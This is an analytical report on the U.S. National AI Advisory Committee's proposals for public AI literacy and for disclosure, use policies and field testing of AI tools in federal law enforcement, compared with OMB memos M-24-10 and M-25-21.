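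A study of 1,000 people supports part of the committee's case. Those with higher AI literacy were less afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought it more capable, but were still slightly less interested in using it. People can fear AI and still use it a lot, so a campaign that reduced fear would not necessarily increase use.

These are correlations, and the researchers did not teach anyone about AI and then measure what changed. Their statistics imply that literacy accounted for about 10% of the differences in receptivity in a representative American sample, but only about 0.5% in the study that measured fear. The results cast doubt on the idea that ignorance keeps people from using AI, but they don't show that lessons would make people less willing to use it.

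The researchers suggest that companies may benefit from aiming AI products at people with low AI literacy and stressing that the products seem magical. This is probably the strongest argument for a public campaign, because companies that follow the advice will market hardest to the people least able to judge what they are buying.

### Informed judgement or wider adoption

In 2023 the committee mostly treated AI literacy as a way to help people understand how companies use their data and make their own informed choices about AI. At its listening sessions that June, representatives of disabled people and LGBTQ+ groups had asked more specifically for help in finding out whether AI had made a discriminatory decision about them. The members also hoped that the public would "embrace" and "trust" AI, but their definition of AI literacy gave risks as much weight as benefits.

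In its January 2025 draft for Trump, NAIAC shifted its emphasis to adoption. It described fear and low AI literacy as "significant barriers" to AI's "wide-scale adoption", and wrote that literacy "encompasses both familiarity with and adoption of AI". It referred to "multiple studies" showing low awareness and adoption but did not name them.

Suppose a nurse learns in a course that chatbots sometimes invent medical references, and stops using one at work. Under the 2023 definition, she has become more literate. Under the 2025 wording, it is unclear whether the course succeeded, because she is more familiar with AI but uses it less. The earlier definition is better because it allows for an informed person deciding not to use AI. The members kept the aim of "informed choices" in the later draft, so they had not abandoned the original idea. They may have been adapting their language to a president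 who wanted faster adoption.

The members now also suggested a White House summit on AI literacy, public videos and online courses, and "AI Basic Training", which would include specialised classes and certificates for people seeking careers in AI. AI Basic Training is closer to the technical training that the 2023 definition left out. They also raised the idea of a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education. The literacy chapter omitted the AI Literacy Fund and the roles for unions and professional bodies.

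### What followed

Members of Congress made similar proposals. In December 2023 Representatives Lisa Blunt Rochester and Larry Bucshon introduced the AI Literacy Act, which would have added AI literacy to the Digital Equity Act, an existing law on digital skills. In 2024 Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz proposed a bill closer to the committee's plan, for a public awareness campaign run by the Commerce Department. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

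On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. He set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and told officials to seek partnerships with companies and nonprofits to produce teaching materials for schools. The partnerships resemble the committee's plan, but the order was mainly for young people. Two weeks later he announced an end to grants under the Digital Equity Act. This undercut the approach of the committee, which had wanted to model its campaign on Biden's digital equity work and later suggested expanding federal spending on digital literacy.

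The administration has also promoted AI literacy for workers. In August 2025 it published *America's Talent Strategy* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), a plan to move workers into high-wage careers and supply businesses with the skills they need. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* followed in February 2026, on the premise that every worker will need basic AI skills. It gives employers, teachers and training providers a common foundation for their courses. The Department of Labor and the National Science Foundation later launched a $224 million programme that builds on the framework, according to BlueHive's article for human resources staff, *DOL and NSF Launch $224M 'AI-Ready America' Initiative*.

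These measures share the committee's aim of spreading basic knowledge of AI, but there is little evidence that the committee inspired them. Its draft reached the administration three months before the education order, so officials could have used it. But Trump had already asked federal agencies in 2019 to support AI training and education, as NAIAC noted in the draft. The Labor Department's definition of AI literacy is also closer to Long and Magerko's than to the committee's. BlueHive quotes it as a "foundational set of competencies" for using and evaluating AI responsibly.

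## Rules for AI in federal agencies and policing

The committee's most detailed advice was about law enforcement's use of AI. In 2024 it proposed that federal agencies disclose more of their AI tools, publish rules and yearly statistics for the riskiest ones, and test them in real police work before fully adopting them. The White House adopted little of this. In 2026 agencies must still publish a list of their AI uses and test high-risk tools before using them, but the current memo from the Office of Management and Budget does not require them to publish the rules for each tool, how often they use it or how well it performed in tests.

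### High-risk AI and the inventory

Most of the proposals build on *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memo known as M-24-10, which Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued in March 2024. The memo set extra safeguards for two classes of AI. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affects their civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to important government services. It is "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The committee calls both kinds "high-risk AI".

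Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet minimum standards for these tools or stop using them. They had to assess a tool's benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

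The AI use case inventory is the list of AI uses that agencies have had to compile since 2020. Under M-24-10, each agency had to update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. From 2024 it also had to identify the uses that affected rights or safety and report how it was managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses.

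### Buying AI, civil rights and data

In October 2023, the committee urged all agencies to prioritize buying AI. In May 2024, it recommended giving them the authority and resources to find new, responsible ways to buy it.

Contracts matter because an agency may have no access to a vendor's code or training data. Young let agencies in that position test a product by sending it queries and checking the answers. She recommended, but did not require, that they obtain documents on a product's limitations and check contractors' claims. An agency that leaves the documents and checks out of its contract may struggle to get them later.

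NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 2 May lists a presentation on ethics and conflicts of interest before the discussion of the procurement paper.

In October 2023 the committee also recommended applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in a way that respects people's rights. The framework is voluntary, and Young only encouraged agencies to draw on it, but she made several civil rights checks compulsory in M-24-10 itself.

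Those checks can conflict with privacy. Suppose a benefits agency wants to check whether its fraud detection software wrongly flags Black claimants more often than white ones. It needs to know the claimants' race, but privacy rules may stop it from collecting that information. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February, a working group was planning a recommendation on the tension between limiting data collection and measuring racial and gender disparities. The committee published its paper on the subject in May.

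### The law enforcement subcommittee

The subcommittee's responsibilities include bias, data security and legal standards. Its members began work in August 2023 under Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida. They included Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief of the Miami police; Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Anthony Bak of the data analysis company Palantir; and Benji Hutchinson of Rank One Computing, which sells face recognition. Another member, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, also sat on the main committee. Most of the others were academics.

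The subcommittee had members who sell policing technology, and it agreed unanimously on its first three proposals, which included telling the public more about that technology. The full committee approved all three on 22 February 2024, with no votes against.

### Tools missing from the inventory

Two of the February proposals concerned exceptions that let agencies leave AI uses off the public list.

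One exception covered "sensitive law enforcement" uses. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (NAIAC, 2024) shows how much the Justice Department had left out. Its 2022 list was one page long and included only one FBI use, a system for analysing crime tips. The FBI had used face recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade, and congressional auditors at GAO had found that three other parts of the department also made significant use of it. The department added a few entries in 2023, but none for face recognition or licence plate readers.

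GAO nevertheless found that the department had met all the inventory requirements. GAO told the committee that the department had classed the missing programmes as sensitive, which it could do without outside oversight.

The committee wanted agencies to start from a strong presumption of disclosure. They could withhold information only if it would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or put officers or the public at risk. These exclusions would cover operational details, but not the general fact that an agency uses a tool or the circumstances in which it might do so. The agency's chief AI officer would have to approve each exclusion.

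The draft had also called for "external review" of these decisions. Members changed this to "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing. The change weakened the proposal, because the committee named no overseer outside the agency, and the chief AI officer works for the agency seeking the secrecy.

The other exception covered AI in "common commercial products", such as word processors and navigation software. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (NAIAC, 2024) points out that anyone can buy face recognition software, and that an agency could build a predictive model in Microsoft Excel. The members wanted the exception to depend on how an agency uses a product, and not to apply when law enforcement uses it in ways that affect rights or safety. Eighteen members voted in favour, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself.

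The members mistakenly wrote in this paper that the phrase "common commercial products" did not seem to appear elsewhere in federal law. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 excludes any "common commercial product" with embedded AI from its definition of an AI system, and gives the same two examples. OMB could still ask agencies to list more than the act requires, but the exception had a firmer legal basis than the committee thought.

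### Use policies and annual summaries

An inventory entry reveals little about what officers may do with a tool. In *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (NAIAC, 2024), the committee therefore proposed that law enforcement agencies write a policy for every high-risk tool. The policy would cover:

- the purposes and offences for which officers may and may not use the tool
- the legal standard for each use, and whether a supervisor or court must approve it
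- who may use the tool and what training they need
- what data the agency collects, how long it keeps the data and who else can see it
- how officers record their use and how supervisors review it

The members argued that an agency can hardly weigh a tool's risks and benefits without deciding how officers will use it. Police departments already rely on written manuals, so written rules for using the tool would be a familiar format.

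David Danks, a committee member and philosopher, noticed a conflict with the exception for sensitive uses. The members resolved the conflict by requiring a policy for every high-risk tool, but the policy had to be public only if the tool belonged in the inventory. An agency that kept a tool out of the inventory could also keep the tool's policy secret.

In May 2024, the committee also proposed yearly statistics in *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (NAIAC, 2024). Each agency would report how often it used a high-risk tool, for what purposes, which kinds of staff used it, what it cost, and when the agency used it on behalf of other agencies. For face recognition, the agency would also break searches down by type of crime and source of the image, such as a phone or public camera.

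These figures would measure how much agencies use face recognition but not how well it works, because the required minimum does not include wrong matches or wrongful arrests. The committee also wanted the Justice Department to set the detailed reporting requirements, although the department's omissions had prompted the committee's proposal on sensitive uses.

### Field testing

Police often rely on tests that the vendor ran in artificial conditions and nobody else checked. The last proposal, *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (NAIAC, 2024), recommended that federal law enforcement agencies test a tool in real police work before fully adopting it. Agencies would compare it with how officers work without it, choose measures that matter to the community, and publish the plan and results even if they rejected the tool. Publishing in either case is valuable because agencies might otherwise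 report only their successes.

An agency could skip the test if another agency had already tested the tool under the same use policy and in similar conditions. State and local police could volunteer for tests at several sites, with federal money and research support.

The committee supplied a checklist that ranks six testing methods. The weakest compares a case in which officers used the tool with a similar one in which they did not. The strongest is a blind randomised trial, in which cases are randomly assigned to get the tool and officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the AI. Randomisation matters because detectives might otherwise use a tool mainly on cases that are easier to solve.

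The committee illustrated its measures with a study of the Miami police's Real Time Crime Center. Violent cases that received the centre's help had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases that did not. If police normally solved 40% of such cases, 66% better odds would raise that to about 53%, not 66%. The study was not a randomised trial, and Aguilar, who helped prepare the committee's paper, was an assistant chief in the same police department.

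The full committee passed the recommendations, with edits, on 22 July 2024. According to the draft agenda from NAIAC (2024), the vote on 4 September was only on the findings, which contain the checklist. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the vote was unanimous and covered the whole report.

### A hypothetical face recognition tool

Under the committee's proposals, a federal agency that wants to buy software for comparing security camera images with a database of photographs would first test it in the field and publish the results. For example, the agency might randomly assign half of 400 robbery cases to the software and half to its usual methods. It would then compare how many robbers each method correctly identified, how many innocent people it wrongly picked out, and whether those errors affected one race more than others.

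If the agency adopted the face recognition software, it would write a use policy. The policy might allow searches in robbery cases but not for minor theft, and forbid officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone. The agency would also add the software to its inventory. It could not leave the software out as a common commercial product, because a match can affect someone's liberty. It could withhold details of a live investigation as sensitive, but not the fact that it uses face recognition.

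A year later, the agency might report 1,200 searches, including 150 for minor theft, which its policy prohibits. People would need both the policy and the statistics to see that officers were breaking the rules, which supports committee member Reggie Townsend's view that the disclosure proposals reinforce each other.

A man arrested after a bad match might never learn that officers had used the software. Committee member Liz O'Sullivan asked whether policies should require disclosure to criminal defendants. The subcommittee replied that the policies were meant to inform the general public, and left her question for possible future work.

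### Secrecy, cost and local police

Townsend also asked whether disclosure could hinder investigations by revealing what agencies can do. Subcommittee members replied that the risk is generally low because inventories contain so little information. The FBI had described its face recognition system in a public privacy assessment in 2019, which supports their view.

That reply works less well for the other proposals, which were meant to give the public much more information. A thief could learn from a published policy which crimes are too minor for a face search. That risk seems acceptable, because a rule about when police may search for someone's face is closer to a law than to an investigative secret. Publishing statistics is harder to defend when the numbers are small. If an agency reported its first two searches for a rare crime, the suspects might guess that it was looking for them. The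 committee did not propose a minimum number below which agencies could withhold a figure.

The committee expected annual summaries to be cheap, because most vendors' software could produce the figures and the FBI already has standard crime categories. Field tests would cost more, because a randomised trial needs many cases and careful records. The option to rely on another agency's test is therefore important.

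Most American police officers work for state or local governments, which OMB does not control. In its statement on M-24-10, the ACLU complained that the memo did not protect people from abuses by state agencies, even those that received federal funds. The federal government could attach conditions to its grants, as it already does when it helps police departments buy body cameras, but Young did not require agencies to do this for AI.

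NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that in April 2024 the subcommittee considered an option that would have required state and local police forces to test their tools without explicitly giving them the resources. Members chose voluntary, funded tests instead. This avoided an unfunded burden, but a police force with a poor tool could decline to test it.

At the same meeting, all six members present supported federal investment in state repositories of body-camera footage. Independent researchers would use computers to search the footage for patterns in how police treat the public. The proposal was on the full committee's agenda for 2 May, but NIST's archive of papers published by January 2025 does not include it. It is unclear whether the committee rejected it or never finished discussing it. Privacy would have been a serious problem because the footage shows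 victims and bystanders as well as officers.

### What the White House adopted

Young's successor, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Neither memo contains much of what the committee proposed.

| Committee proposal | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
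| Narrow the "sensitive law enforcement" exception | Partial: agencies must publish totals for uses they leave out | No limit on the exception, and no requirement to publish totals |
| Narrow the "common commercial products" exception | Left to later OMB instructions | Left to later OMB instructions |
| Publish a use policy for each high-risk tool | Not required | Not required |
| Publish yearly statistics on use | Not required | Not required |
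| Test in the field and publish the results | Real-world testing, with no clear duty to publish | Testing before use, with no duty to publish |

Observers disagreed about how fully M-24-10 addressed sensitive uses. In *White House AI Policy* (2024), the Policing Project welcomed updated inventory guidance that "appears to close a loophole" the Justice Department had used to obscure the FBI's face recognition. The ACLU warned that exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information could still undermine the memo.

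Even if the loophole closed, the committee may not deserve the credit. It voted only five weeks before Young issued the memo, and it had cited a similar argument that the Brennan Center for Justice sent to OMB in December 2023. The field testing proposal could not have influenced M-24-10, because the committee wrote it to help agencies carry out a testing rule already in the memo.

The committee did not urge the new president to adopt these ideas. The law enforcement chapter of its January 2025 draft report covers crimes committed with AI and contains no rules for how police use it. The shared testing system in the chapter on government might find a faulty model, but it would be a poor substitute for a field test, which also shows how officers respond to the model's mistakes.

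### What agencies must disclose in 2026

Vought's memo emphasized speed, but he kept much of the Biden system. He merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one class, "high-impact AI", with a similar definition. He presumed that many police uses were high-impact, including face recognition, crime forecasting, tracking vehicles and identifying suspects. By April 2026 agencies had to document that these tools met minimum standards or safely stop using them.

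The standards are weaker in several ways. Agencies must offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but they no longer have to tell people when AI contributes to a decision against them, and people will find it difficult to appeal a face match they don't know about. Vought also dropped the explicit duty to compare a tool's performance across demographic groups, which removes one of the strongest reasons for agencies to collect the data that the committee wanted.

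He exempted small, temporary pilots from the minimum standards if the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies must still apply the standards where practicable and let people opt out when possible, but suspects will rarely be able to opt out of a face recognition trial. A field test could qualify as a pilot, so an agency might run one with fewer safeguards than the committee intended.

Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must still publish its inventory at least once a year, and OMB sets the contents and scope. Agencies must also summarize publicly, with reasons, each waiver and each decision that a use on Vought's list is not high-impact. Large agencies must publish an AI strategy.

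The committee had criticised the FBI for its single inventory entry. The FBI listed 19 AI uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025, and the Justice Department as a whole listed 315, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. The increase could reflect wider use of AI as well as greater openness. The department merges tools that several of its agencies use into single entries, which can make it harder to see how each agency uses them.
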